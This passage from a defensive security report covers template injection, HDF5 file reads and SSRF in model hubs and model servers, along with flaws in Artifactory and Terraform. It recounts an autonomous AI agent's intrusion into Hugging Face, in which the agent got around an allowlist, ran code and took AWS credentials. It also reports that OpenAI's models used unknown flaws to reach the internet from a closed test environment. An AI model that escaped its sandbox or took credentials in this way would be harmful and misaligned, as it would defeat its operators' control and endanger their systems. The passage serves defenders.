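Each entry in a reference file gives a name, the address of a real file, the offset where the wanted bytes start, and the number of bytes to read. A climate archive might consist of thousands of large files in cloud storage, and a scientist who needs one region can read just the bytes for that region instead of copying whole files. A tool called kerchunk creates these reference files.

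Listing every piece can make a reference file very long, so the format also allows a rule that generates entries. Suppose a file contains three daily records of 1,000 bytes each. A rule can let `i` run from 0 to 2 and give the offset as the expression `i * 1000`. The library uses Jinja2 to evaluate the expression for each value of `i`, which gives offsets of 0, 1,000 and 2,000. A field that should end up as a number can therefore start out as a template.

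According to Hugging Face, the agent put a template in the offset field of a reference specification in a dataset's configuration. Forkast reports that the agent tested the server with `7*7` and the server returned 49. A later template ran Python code inside the worker, which gave the agent its foothold in Hugging Face's network. The agent may have found this route by reading the worker's source code, which the HDF5 flaw had already exposed.

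The library expects a whole number in this field, but fsspec's source code converts the value only after Jinja2 has rendered the template. If a template output "hello", the conversion would fail, but any code in the template would already have run. Checking a model after unpickling it has the same problem. A type check would help only if it ran on the original field, before rendering.

Two other safeguards were missing. The loader let a stranger choose the reference filesystem, although a preview worker could have allowed only ordinary storage types. The renderer evidently gave the template access to Python's internals. An error report on Lightrun shows that an older version of fsspec rendered reference files with ordinary Jinja2. The current version uses Jinja2's sandbox, which is designed to block this sort of attack, so Hugging Face's worker was probably running the older kind of code.

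By default, fsspec replaces simple names in a template instead of interpreting the template with Jinja2. The documentation in its source code calls this default "the safe option" and states that simple replacement works for every reference file kerchunk produces. A hub would therefore lose very little by refusing reference files that need full Jinja2, and it could do so before opening anything.

Hugging Face says that it closed the code-execution paths used in the intrusion. Other operators can remove the easy route to code execution by updating fsspec to a sandboxed version, but they also need to check the file paths in reference files. A reference file directs the reader to another file, and by default fsspec can read local ones. With a sandboxed template, or no template, a stranger could still try to make the worker read its own secrets, as the agent did with HDF5.

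### How Hugging Face's two accounts fit together

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that a malicious dataset had used two code-execution paths, "a remote-code dataset loader and a template-injection in a dataset configuration". The timeline of 27 July instead lists the HDF5 file read and the Jinja2 template injection.

The template injection is clearly the same flaw in both accounts, but the other flaw is harder to match. A "remote-code dataset loader" normally means a program that runs Python files from the dataset's own repository, whereas the HDF5 flaw only disclosed local files.

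Elastic treats the timeline as a clarification of the first disclosure, which is the most likely explanation. Hugging Face published the first account three days after the last recorded action, while it was still assessing the damage. The timeline is based on a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions and explains each flaw in detail. Both accounts place the entry point in the software that loads datasets, so the first may have described that loader too broadly. Alternatively, investigators may have found and closed a separate path for running Python files, but the timeline lists only two ways in. The timeline is therefore the better guide for anyone assessing their own systems, and banning Python files from datasets might not have stopped the intrusion.

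### Formats that execute, point elsewhere or only hold values

The two July flaws need different defences because the HDF5 file pointed to data, while the template contained instructions. Sorting file formats by what the software reading them does with their contents helps in choosing a defence.

| Kind of format | What the reader does | Examples | What a malicious file can achieve | Main check |
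|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executes | Calls functions or evaluates expressions from the file | Pickle, Jinja2 templates | Code execution with the reader's permissions | Restrict what the file can call, and isolate the reader |
| Points elsewhere | Opens other files or addresses named in the file | HDF5 with external storage, ONNX with separate weight files, fsspec reference files without templates | Disclosure of local files, or requests from the server's network position | Refuse references, or check each one before following it |
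| Only holds values | Returns numbers and text | Safetensors, plain JSON | Misleading or oversized values, or an attack on a bug in the reader | Check types and sizes |

A file that refers to resources outside itself can expose credentials even if it passes a scan for dangerous functions, as one did in July. Exposed credentials can be as useful to an attacker as running code. Formats that allow such references are easy to overlook because people often describe them as data-only. Most advice about model files also grew out of experience with pickle, so it focuses on whether a format can execute code or only hold values.

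The same file can belong in different rows depending on the program that opens it. An fsspec reference file points to data elsewhere when templates are off and executes when full Jinja2 is on. The safetensors reader treats a file as holding only values, but FlexTok turned the file's metadata into function calls. The file extension is therefore not enough to decide how a worker should treat an upload. The hub's operators have to know which features are switched on in their own reader and in the libraries it calls.

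A hub could avoid both July flaws by previewing only formats that hold plain values and reading dataset configurations the same way. But it could then no longer preview scientific datasets in HDF5. A less drastic option is to keep HDF5 but turn off external storage, external links, virtual datasets and unapproved plug-ins, which most uploaded files probably don't need.

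## Server-side request forgery in model hubs and model servers

The HDF5 flaw let an attacker choose which local file Hugging Face's worker opened. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker instead chooses a network address and uses the server's access to reach it. The server may have that access only because of its position in the network.

Suppose a company runs a model server and an internal dashboard on the same private network. A firewall keeps outsiders away from the dashboard, which has no password because only machines inside the network can reach it. If the model server fetches any address its users supply, an outsider can give it the dashboard's address. The request then comes from inside the network, so the dashboard answers it.

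A server may have a legitimate reason to fetch an address that a user supplies, such as downloading a picture the user wants described. The fetch becomes request forgery when it reaches something the user could not have reached directly. This definition is slightly too narrow, because an attacker can also use a server to hide the origin of an attack on someone else's website, but it covers the cases that matter most to a hub.

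In full-response SSRF, the attacker can read the reply to the server's request, whereas in blind SSRF the server does not pass the reply on. Blind SSRF is weaker, but an attacker can still learn which internal services exist from error messages and response times. The attacker can test whether a server fetches addresses by supplying the address of a machine they control and watching for a request. A blind request can also do damage if the internal service acts on it.

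### Why model systems fetch so much

Many model servers copy the request format of OpenAI's API, in which a message can contain the URL of an image, which the server downloads and passes to the model. Some servers accept audio and video in the same way. Agents that open web pages and systems that look up documents before answering also fetch URLs that may come from a user or from text the user supplied.

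Model hubs also make outbound requests for other reasons. A dataset's configuration can list files by URL, which a preview worker then has to retrieve. An administrator may load a model's weights from a remote URL. Hubs also offer webhooks, which send a message to a URL the user chooses when an event occurs, such as a new commit to a repository.

These features expose different amounts of the response to a forged request. A dataset preview shows its contents to the person who uploaded the configuration, so an attacker can sometimes read the full response. Webhook requests are usually blind, although some services display the reply to help with debugging. An image loader falls between the two because it may report an error when it receives something other than an image.

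### The metadata service and other targets

The metadata service is the most valuable common target. On AWS, its address is normally 169.254.169.254, a link-local address that works only on a machine's immediate network, so nobody can reach it from the internet. The service issues temporary credentials with the permissions of the role the operator assigned to the machine.

Programs can use temporary cloud credentials to read cloud storage without a stored password, but these credentials can also work from outside the machine. An attacker who obtains them through one forged request can therefore keep access after the operator fixes the original flaw, until the credentials expire. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), an analysis by a cloud-security company, points out that machines running vision-language models often have broad roles, covering model files, training data and sometimes other cloud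 accounts.

Other targets are on the server itself or close to it. The loopback address, 127.0.0.1, always means "this machine". Programs that listen only there, such as databases, caches and administration pages, often have weak authentication or none. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an advisory for the model server vLLM, gives an example from llm-d, a system that coordinates several model servers. An attacker could make vLLM call an internal interface that reports how much working memory the servers are using. A false report could lead llm-d to start or stop servers at the wrong time, or even shut the system down, and the attacker would not need to read any reply.

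### Two ways of asking for credentials

The two versions of AWS's metadata service differ in how a program requests information. The older one, IMDSv1, answers a single GET request, the kind a browser sends to read a page. An image loader sends the same kind of request, so if an attacker gives it the metadata address, the service cannot distinguish the forged request from a legitimate one.

In the newer version, IMDSv2, the program must first send a PUT request, normally used for uploads, to obtain a session token. It then attaches the token as a header to each GET request. A typical image loader sends only GET requests and does not let the user add headers, so it can neither obtain the token nor attach it. The operator must also turn off IMDSv1, because a machine that accepts both versions is still open to a plain GET request. Sysdig rates this setting as the best-value protection against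 such flaws.

A session token does not stop an attacker who can run code on the machine, since code can send a PUT request as easily as a GET. The hop limit helps by restricting how far the reply containing the token can travel. Each routing step lowers a counter in the packet by one, and a router drops the packet when the counter runs out. With a limit of 1, the reply can reach the machine itself but not a container on a separate virtual network inside it. A container that shares the machine's own network can still receive the token.

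| What the attacker has | IMDSv1 on | Token required | Token required, hop limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the address in a GET request | Credentials within reach | Blocked | Blocked |
| Control of the request's type and headers too, on a server outside a container | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |
| Code in a container with its own virtual network | Within reach | Within reach | Blocked |
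| Code in a container that shares the machine's network | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |

The July 2026 intrusion illustrates the third row. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary by a maker of machine-learning tools, the agent obtained AWS credentials through IMDSv2 after running code in one of Hugging Face's pods. IMDSv2's session token was not designed to prevent this. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* recommends requiring the token and setting the hop limit to 1, or blocking the metadata address for every pod that does not share its machine's network.

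### Documented flaws in model servers

In an early case, researchers found in 2023 that the default settings of TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch, let an unauthenticated user make it download a model from any URL (CVE-2023-43654). The server could then load that model, so the request forgery could lead to code execution.

Three later flaws follow the same basic pattern, in which a server downloads whatever address a user puts in a request.

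| | BentoML | vLLM | LMDeploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-54381 | CVE-2025-6242 | CVE-2026-33626 |
| Made public | July 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Affected versions | 1.4.0 to before 1.4.19 | 0.5.0 to before 0.11.0 | Before 0.12.3 |
| Access needed | None | Low-level privileges | None |
| Severity | 9.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Fix | Address check, later repaired | List of permitted domains | Address check |
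| Evidence of attacks | Working demonstration | None known in October 2025 | Attempts against a decoy server |

BentoML, a toolkit for turning models into web services, had a flaw in a feature that let users upload a file by giving its address. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54381* (2025) notes that the documentation promoted this feature, so every service built with the affected versions was exposed by default. The existing check only confirmed that the address was a web address. GCVE's *GHSA-mrmq-3q62-6cc8* (2025), a copy of the original advisory, recommended adding an allowlist. Judging by the code changes in SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54381*, the developers instead wrote a function that looks up the address and decides whether it is safe. The security company Tenable then found a way around this first patch. BentoML's developers have since fully fixed the flaw, so operators should install a current version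 instead of stopping at 1.4.19.

vLLM already had a setting that restricted which local files it could open as media, but it had no equivalent for network addresses. The advisory's fix is an option listing the domains from which vLLM may fetch media. An operator probably has to fill in this list as well as upgrade. When the vulnerability became public on 7 October 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE (2025).

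LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also serves vision-language models. Its image-loading function did not check for internal addresses, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Version 0.12.3 added a check.

The severity scores make the flaws look more different than they are. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54381* (2025) shows that BentoML's 9.9 is based on an easy attack that needs no account, and includes harm to systems beyond BentoML itself. vLLM's score is based on a harder attack by someone with some privileges. LMDeploy's is based on an easy attack without an account, but counts only the loss of confidential information. The harm any of the three could do depends mostly on what the server can reach, which the score cannot take into account. An operator with a vLLM server beside an unprotected metadata service has more reason to fix the flaw quickly than one whose BentoML server can reach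 nothing internal.

### Twelve hours from advisory to attack

The best evidence of attackers' interest is for the LMDeploy flaw. Sysdig set up a honeypot, a decoy server running a vulnerable version, shortly after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page on 21 April 2026. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared there. GitHub had carried the advisory on LMDeploy's own page since 18 April, so an attacker who watched that page would have had about three and a half days to prepare.

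The attacker sent ten distinct requests in eight minutes. The attacker first told the image loader to fetch credentials from the AWS metadata service, then tried to reach Redis, which is often used as a cache, on the server's loopback address. Next, the attacker gave the server an outside address to see whether it would connect, and read the server's API description. After testing an unprotected management command, the attacker returned to the image loader and tried three more loopback addresses in 36 seconds, including one with MySQL's usual port.

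No working attack code was public at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which was apparently enough to build an attack. Sysdig argues that language models now make it easy to turn such an advisory into an attack. That is plausible, but ten simple requests don't show whether this attacker used one.

A honeypot also records what an attacker tried, but not whether the attack would have worked elsewhere. The metadata service returns credentials as text, which an image loader would normally fail to read as an image. Whether the attacker saw the credentials would then depend on the error message or on what the server passed to the model. The port scans would probably have worked better, because an error alone can show that a service exists.

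Even so, a company that installs updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks. Operators can apply the metadata settings and limit outgoing traffic before anyone finds a flaw. For those who can't upgrade LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests turning off its vision features or putting another server in front of it to remove or rewrite image addresses.

### What a sound URL check has to cover

The difficulty is that a web address is text, while the server connects to a numerical address. Several things can happen between the two, and a sound check has to deal with each of them:

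- **The scheme.** This is the part at the start, such as `https`. Some schemes refer to local files or to other kinds of service, so the check should accept only `https`, and `http` if users need it.
- **The host name.** The program should separate the address into its parts with a proper parser and compare the whole host name. Comparing the beginning of the text is not enough, because a web address can have a user name before the host. It can therefore start with a trusted site's name and lead elsewhere. Hugging Face's Transformers library had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-3777), which Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026021779* (2026) rates as low severity.
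- **The numerical address.** Anyone who owns a domain can make its name point to an internal address. The server therefore has to look the name up and check the result against the loopback, private, link-local and other reserved ranges. If the lookup returns several addresses, it has to check them all.
- **Later lookups.** A name can point to a public address during the check and to 127.0.0.1 a moment later, when the download begins. If the download code does its own lookup, the earlier check was of a different address.
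- **Redirects.** A harmless website can reply with an instruction to fetch another address. Many download libraries follow it automatically, so every redirect needs the same check as the original address.
- **IPv6.** The newer addressing system has its own loopback, private and link-local ranges. It also has notations that contain an older IPv4 address, and the check should convert these before comparing them. A check that knows only the IPv4 ranges can miss a machine that is also available over IPv6.

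The address check is most reliable inside the connection code, immediately before the server connects. The server looks up the host name once, checks the resulting IP address and connects to that exact address, so there is no second lookup that could return a different one. This also covers redirects, since each one needs a new connection. The server still has to use the original host name when it verifies the website's security certificate, or encrypted connections will fail.

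BentoML and LMDeploy each wrote their own function to decide whether an address is safe, and BentoML's first attempt failed. A company that runs several model servers would do better to check addresses in one place than to rely on every project to get these details right.

### Denylists, allowlists and outbound proxies

A denylist of addresses is more practical than a denylist of pickle functions, because the reserved address ranges are few and public. For a vision model that has to accept images from anywhere on the web, blocking internal addresses may be the only kind of URL check that still lets users load images by URL.

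A denylist works only if it covers whole ranges of addresses. Amazon's container service, for example, has a separate metadata address, 169.254.170.2, which a rule blocking only the usual address would miss. A denylist also permits every public address, so the server can still contact an attacker's machine or reach a company service that has a public address but trusts requests from the company's own machines.

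An allowlist is stronger when the server needs only a few known sources. Its main weakness is that a permitted site may redirect requests elsewhere. The vLLM advisory classifies the flaw partly as an open redirect, in which a site sends visitors to an address an outsider chose. An allowlist also doesn't check a file's contents, which matters if strangers can upload to the permitted site.

The third option is an outbound proxy, a separate server that makes all requests to user-supplied addresses. The model server's firewall allows connections to the proxy but not to the internet or internal services. The proxy looks up hostnames, checks addresses and follows redirects, and the operator gives it no route to anything internal. A mistake in the URL check then does much less harm, because the forged request comes from a machine with little access for an attacker to exploit.

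According to the vLLM advisory, surrounding infrastructure cannot easily solve the problem. It is hard to write rules that block only the bad requests, because a system such as llm-d cannot easily distinguish requests vLLM makes for its own purposes from requests to addresses supplied by users. The solution is to separate the two by having a small process fetch user-supplied media through the proxy, while the model server keeps only the few internal connections it needs.

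The proxy is also software that can have flaws, so it should hold no valuable credentials and have no access to internal services.

In some cases users can send the image itself in the request instead of its address, so the server does not have to fetch anything. This makes requests larger and is less convenient, but it removes this source of SSRF. A company that builds both the model server and the user's application can often make the change without users noticing.

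### Hugging Face's allowlist in July 2026

In the July 2026 intrusion, according to the security company Anzenna, the agent first attacked Hugging Face's preview pipeline with ordinary SSRF, giving a worker the address of the cloud metadata service. The `datasets` library had an allowlist that permitted only addresses on Hugging Face's own platform in dataset configurations, so it rejected the address with the error "not an hf path".

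The library refused before making any request, so the agent could not learn about the internal network from response times or connection errors. It might have done so if the library had made the request and hidden the reply. The agent then turned to the HDF5 file read and the template injection, neither of which required the worker to fetch a forbidden address.

Accounts of the incident disagree about whether the allowlist failed. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, calls the file read a bypass of the allowlist, and Hatagale argues that such lists can be bypassed through local file operations. Anzenna counts the allowlist among the controls that held. Anzenna's description is more accurate, because no forbidden address got through and a rule about remote addresses could not be expected to govern local files. If Hugging Face had treated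 the incident as a failure of the URL check and only tightened the list, both of the flaws the agent used would have remained.

The allowlist's effect is harder to judge. If the worker's machine accepted IMDSv1 requests, the refusal may have prevented an immediate theft of cloud credentials. If the machine required a session token, a plain fetch would probably have failed anyway. Anzenna concludes that the allowlist set the agent back by only one move. A less patient attacker might have given up, but this one lost almost nothing from failed attempts.

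The agent later reached the metadata service by running code in the pod. The allowlist was part of the data-loading library and checked only the addresses that passed through it, so the agent's own code could open connections without being checked. A network rule blocking pods from the metadata address would have applied to both the library and the agent's code. Hugging Face added such a rule after the incident, according to noze.

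Hatagale recommends a broader rule that blocks all outgoing connections except those an operator has approved. This seems practical for preview workers, since they mostly need the hub's own storage and database. The rule would not have stopped the HDF5 file read, which did not need a connection the rule would block.

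## Request forgery through Terraform registries and package proxies

Blocking outgoing connections suits a preview worker better than a package proxy, which must fetch files from outside for its users. Many package formats also require the proxy to follow addresses in a registry's replies. Terraform is a good example because its developer, HashiCorp, documents each step of a download.

Terraform needs a separate plug-in, called a provider, for each kind of service it manages, such as Amazon's cloud or a domain name system. It downloads these providers from a registry.

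### How Terraform installs a provider

Every provider has an address made up of the registry's host name, a namespace (usually the organisation that publishes the provider) and a type. If a configuration leaves out the host name, Terraform uses the public registry, so `hashicorp/aws` means `registry.terraform.io/hashicorp/aws`. According to HashiCorp's *Provider Registry Protocol Reference*, installation then works like this:

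1. Terraform fetches a short discovery document from the registry's host, which gives the base address of the provider service.
2. Terraform requests the list of available versions and picks the newest one that the configuration allows.
3. Terraform requests a description of the package for that version, operating system and processor type.
4. The description contains three more addresses, for the provider's ZIP archive, a list of checksums and a signature for that list. Terraform downloads from these addresses.
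5. Terraform checks the signature, and checks that the archive matches its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

The addresses in step 4 can be on any host. In HashiCorp's sample, the description comes from `registry.terraform.io`, but all three addresses are on `releases.hashicorp.com`. A registry can give a relative address for the archive, which keeps that download on its own host, but the protocol does not require this.

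Terraform can only check the signature after downloading the files, so the check cannot stop requests to harmful addresses. The description also supplies the public keys for checking the signature, so an attacker who ran a registry could list their own key and pass the check. The signature is more useful against someone who tampers with the archive on a separate download server.

HashiCorp has a separate protocol for mirrors, which hold copies of providers from other registries. The sample reply in HashiCorp's *Provider Network Mirror Protocol Reference* gives the archive's location as a plain file name, so the archive is on the mirror, but each request to a mirror includes the original registry's host name. A mirror that only serves stored copies can use that name as a label, while one that fetches missing providers on demand needs a list of the hosts it may contact.

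### What changes when a proxy does the downloading

In a closed network, the machine running Terraform cannot reach HashiCorp's download server. The operator can instead set up what Artifactory calls a remote repository, a caching proxy for an outside registry. Terraform sends its requests to the proxy, which forwards them to the registry.

If the proxy returned the package description unchanged, Terraform would try to download the archive directly and the firewall would block the request. The proxy therefore has to replace the addresses in the description with its own, and fetch the files from the original addresses when Terraform requests them.

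The proxy therefore contacts hosts that its administrator never entered. The administrator may have configured only `registry.terraform.io`, but the registry's reply also points the proxy to `releases.hashicorp.com`. If the proxy refused every host except the configured one, it could not download HashiCorp's own providers.

An attacker who controls a registry that the proxy uses could supply an address in the registry's reply. An attacker could also supply one in a user request, if the proxy lets the request determine which original address to fetch.

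### The Terraform flaw in Artifactory

JFrog published CVE-2026-65924, a full-response SSRF vulnerability in Artifactory, on 27 July 2026. According to the NVD entry, any logged-in user could make Artifactory send web requests to arbitrary destinations and receive the replies. An attacker did not need an account if the Terraform repository allowed anonymous access.

JFrog describes the flaw in one sentence and does not explain which check was missing or how the attacker supplied the address. The registry protocol requires a proxy to follow addresses from elsewhere, which is a likely cause, but this is an inference. The NVD describes what a user could do, so the address more likely came from a user's request than from a malicious registry.

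JFrog had already fixed its cloud service when it disclosed the Terraform flaw, but companies that run their own copy have to upgrade. They should install a version later than the July ones, because on 28 August JFrog announced a critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329, that could give administrator rights to anyone who can reach an Artifactory server in its default configuration. An administrator can create remote repositories that point to new destinations, so an attacker with those rights might not need the Terraform flaw.

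| Release line | Versions with the Terraform flaw | Terraform flaw fixed in | August's critical flaw fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.111 and older | All before 7.111.18 | 7.111.18 | 7.111.21 |
| 7.117 | 7.117.0 to before 7.117.25 | 7.117.25 | 7.117.28 |
| 7.125 | 7.125.0 to before 7.125.18 | 7.125.18 | 7.125.20 |
| 7.133 | 7.133.0 to before 7.133.27 | 7.133.27 | 7.133.29 |
| 7.146 | 7.146.0 to before 7.146.34 | 7.146.34 | 7.146.38 |
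| 7.161 | 7.161.0 to before 7.161.15 | 7.161.15 | 7.161.20 |

### Why a medium score can understate the risk

*CVE-2026-65924* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, gives the Terraform flaw a medium severity score of 6.5. The score reflects an easy attack over the network by someone with low privileges, with a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity or availability. It also reflects an unchanged scope, meaning the harm stays within the vulnerable system's security boundary.

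Two of these assumptions depend on the installation. If anonymous access is on, the attacker needs no privileges. If the forged requests reach other internal services, the scope has arguably changed. The standard CVSS 3.1 formula gives these scores for the four combinations:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs an account | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Anonymous access is on | 7.5 | 8.6 |

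When the scope is unchanged, the formula adds the impact and exploitability scores and rounds up. The published score is 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, rounded up to 6.5. If a server allows anonymous access, the exploitability score rises to 3.89 and the total rounds up to 7.5, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

JFrog's advisories are inconsistent about scope. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-70551* (2026) lists a score of 8.5 for a similar flaw in Artifactory's handling of version-control (VCS) repositories. That score counts the scope as changed and adds a small loss of integrity. JFrog does not explain why forged requests would cross a security boundary in that case but not in the Terraform one.

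Even a score of 8.6 would understate the risk in a closed network. SSRF usually helps an outsider reach internal services. Here, the attacker may already be inside, perhaps as a compromised build job or untrusted code under test, and the firewall is supposed to keep that code from getting out.

If the proxy is the only machine with a route to the internet, and it will send a request anywhere and return the reply, every machine that can reach it effectively has internet access. Untrusted code could use the proxy to download tools, or to send out stolen data by putting it in the addresses it requests. The operator then loses the isolation of the whole network, in addition to the loss of confidentiality counted in the CVSS score.

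In July 2026, OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws in a self-hosted copy of Artifactory to reach the internet from a closed test environment, according to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), which gives no CVE numbers for the flaws.

CVSS lets operators recalculate a score for their own environment, but it has no setting for a server that is the network's only outbound route. Operators have to identify such a server themselves and treat its update as urgent, whatever the published score.

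### One product or a common problem?

JFrog published six SSRF flaws in Artifactory in July and August 2026. They affected at least seven kinds of repository:

| CVE | Repositories affected | Severity | What JFrog has published about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65618 | Pub, Terraform and Docker | Medium | Poor URL validation could expose internal services and cached replies |
| CVE-2026-65923 | Ansible | Medium (6.8) | Poor URL validation, under specific access conditions |
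| CVE-2026-65924 | Terraform | Medium (6.5) | Arbitrary destinations, with the reply returned |
| CVE-2026-65925 | Cargo | Medium (6.5) | Read access is enough, and the reply is returned |
| CVE-2026-70548 | CocoaPods | Low | Requests to remote repositories, under specific circumstances |
| CVE-2026-70551 | VCS | High (8.5) | A reader can replace the configured origin or supply a full address |

The Ansible flaw is harder to exploit than the Terraform one, but MITRE's *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026) gives it a slightly higher score because it can also damage integrity. stack.watch's *CVE-2026-70548* (2026) lists a difficult attack on CocoaPods repositories whose only effect is a slight loss of availability. The Cargo flaw is the closest match to the Terraform one, with the same score and affected versions in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925*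 (2026).

Some of the evidence suggests that Artifactory's design contributed to these flaws. One flaw affected three package formats, according to stack.watch's *CVE-2026-65618 Artifactory URL Validation Exposes Internal Services* (2026), so those formats probably shared some faulty code. JFrog fixed that flaw in version 7.133.6, but Terraform repositories in the 7.133 line remained vulnerable to CVE-2026-65924 until version 7.133.27. The earlier fix for Terraform addresses evidently did not cover every way of supplying an address. If Artifactory had sent all outgoing requests through one component with one check, JFrog might have been able to fix several of these flaws together.

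Each package format a proxy supports also adds a place where a programmer can forget to check an address. Different groups designed Pub for Dart, Cargo for Rust and CocoaPods for Apple's platforms. Each format has its own way of telling a program where to find a package, so a proxy needs separate code for each one.

Other tools that handle software packages and infrastructure code have had SSRF flaws. Terrascan, a scanner for infrastructure as code, could run as a server that fetched files from any address without requiring a login. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-47357* reports that an attacker's website could redirect the download to a local file on Terrascan's machine. Terrascan's download library could also send stored passwords to the attacker. Moroney (2026), in *CVE-2026-24117 jfrog-cli*, records an SSRF flaw in Rekor, a public log of software signatures.

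The number of Artifactory flaws also depends on how hard people looked for them. JFrog's advisory page lists 43 flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026, none of which was SSRF. JFrog did not list any older version of Artifactory as unaffected by the four SSRF flaws from July, so they were probably present for years before anyone reported them.

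Fetching many package formats most likely creates the risk, and Artifactory's scattered checks probably made it worse. This evidence can't establish whether Artifactory is less secure than its competitors, which would require an equally thorough search of another proxy. A company that uses a different product should test how that product handles addresses instead of relying on its shorter list of CVEs.

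### A deserialisation flaw in the same server

The July advisories also included CVE-2026-65617, a deserialisation flaw in Artifactory's package handling with a severity score of 8.8. A user with low privileges could exploit it under certain repository conditions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65617* (2026) says this may allow remote code execution in a package service container. NCSC-NL's *NCSC-2026-0272* (2026), the Dutch government's advisory on the July flaws, also warns of unauthorised code execution or changes to data.

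Package proxies usually read the information inside packages, for example to build an index or answer a search. If a format stores that information as serialised objects, the proxy may deserialise them. JFrog does not name the format involved, so this is only a plausible explanation.

JFrog fixed an earlier flaw of this type in Artifactory, CVE-2022-0573, in 2022. It also had a score of 8.8 and let a low-privileged user run code by sending a malicious serialised object. A third deserialisation flaw, CVE-2026-68756, became public on 12 August 2026, but the attacker first needed write access to stored session data.

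Better address checks would not stop code running in the proxy's container. That code may also be able to read the passwords the proxy uses for outside registries, depending on how the operator has separated the containers. The same July releases fixed CVE-2026-65617 and the Terraform flaw, so an operator who put off the upgrade because the Terraform flaw was rated only medium would also have left the more serious CVE-2026-65617 open.

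### Running a stranger's Terraform configuration

An attacker does not need a flaw in a proxy if they can get someone to run Terraform on a configuration the attacker wrote. `terraform init` downloads providers and modules (reusable pieces of configuration). `terraform plan` works out what changes the configuration would make, and `terraform apply` makes them. A plan can run code, although people often treat it as a harmless preview.

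Part of the risk comes from providers, which are ordinary programs that run on the same machine as Terraform. The configuration can name a provider from any registry, so whoever writes it can choose a program for that machine to download and run. The writer can also make Terraform contact a host of their choice to look for a provider, before any provider runs.

Data sources are another risk. They look up information that a configuration needs, such as the name of the current cloud region. Terraform usually reads them during the plan, but postpones some reads until apply. The `external` data source runs a separate program to get its information. Snyk's *Gitflops dangers of Terraform automation platforms* shows how a pull request can include both a program and a data source that runs it during the plan.

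Many teams automatically run `terraform plan` on every pull request so that reviewers can see its effects. trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026) explains that an attacker can get code to run just by opening a pull request, then close it after the plan has run. Required reviews and protected branches don't prevent this, because they only control what gets merged.

According to HashiCorp's *Security model*, both plan and apply can execute arbitrary code with access to all of a workspace's variables and its state, which is Terraform's record of the resources it manages. For security purposes, therefore, "the plan permission is equivalent to the write permission", and the separate plan permission only prevents accidents.

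The code also gets the machine's network access, which often includes the metadata service. Hacking the Cloud's *Terraform Enterprise metadata service* describes how a run on Terraform Enterprise, HashiCorp's self-hosted product, could obtain the host's cloud credentials. The run might also reach other machines on the network and services on the host.

HashiCorp confirms that Terraform Enterprise does not block access to the metadata service by default. Older installations have a setting that blocks it, which HashiCorp recommends turning on. Newer ones lack this setting, according to HashiCorp's *How to Block Remote Worker Access to Instance Metadata Endpoint*, so operators have to create the block themselves. A company that moved to the newer version could lose this protection without noticing. HashiCorp does not recommend the block for workspaces that get their credentials from the metadata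 service, although a malicious plan could steal the most from those workspaces.

A team can reduce the risk by requiring someone to review an outside contributor's configuration before the automated plan starts. The reviewer has to check the scripts, providers and modules as well as the list of resources. Planning such changes on a temporary machine with no production credentials is also safer, though some plans will fail because they need to look up real resources.

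HashiCorp's *Terraform security 5 foundational practices* recommends specifying the source and version of each approved provider and module. This protects a team's own configuration from unexpected changes, but an attacker who writes the configuration can specify a different provider or module. The restriction on providers therefore has to be in the settings of the machine that runs Terraform, which can direct all provider downloads to an approved mirror. The `external` data source needs a separate rule because it can run an unapproved program even if its provider is approved.

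### Limiting what a package proxy can fetch

Turning off anonymous access is the simplest change. It has been off by default in new Artifactory installations since versions 6.12.0 and 7.0.0, but an older server may have kept it on through upgrades. Even with anonymous access off, a flaw, CVE-2026-42018, could cause Artifactory to give an anonymous user's token to someone who had not logged in. JFrog published the fix on 12 August, so an operator who relies on this setting needs a version that includes it.

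This mainly protects against people without accounts. Every job in a build network usually has credentials for the proxy because it needs to install packages. Malicious code in a job can use those credentials, and read access was enough to exploit the Cargo and VCS flaws. Giving each job access only to the package formats it needs would reduce the number of flaws such code could exploit.

The operator can also restrict each remote repository to a fixed list of hosts. The sample in the protocol suggests that HashiCorp's own providers need only two, `registry.terraform.io` and `releases.hashicorp.com`. Other publishers often keep their archives on GitHub, and allowing it makes the list less useful. GitHub hosts files from millions of people, so malicious code could still download tools from it, and perhaps send data out if it had a GitHub account.

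A firewall outside Artifactory should enforce the same list, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the proxy's code or gains administrator rights can bypass the proxy's own check. OpenAI similarly now restricts outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations, enforces this with independent firewalls, and looks for indirect routes through shared services. The firewall should also block the proxy from internal addresses that it doesn't need. Requests from the proxy to other programs on the same machine never cross the network, so the firewall cannot stop them. Those programs need their own passwords.

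For networks that run untrusted code, the operator can also stop the proxy from fetching anything on demand. A separate machine, which the untrusted code cannot reach, downloads approved packages and copies them to the internal server. The internal server then needs no route to the internet, and without one a forged request can reach only internal addresses. Somebody has to approve each new package and version, which would slow down ordinary developers but may be acceptable for a test environment whose package list rarely changes.

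## What a compromised worker can reach, and how to limit it

Restricted loaders, scanners, template sandboxes and address checks have all failed at least once, so a hub that opens millions of strangers' files should expect one of them to run code eventually. The harm then depends on which credentials the worker holds and what it can reach over the network. The best public evidence comes from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

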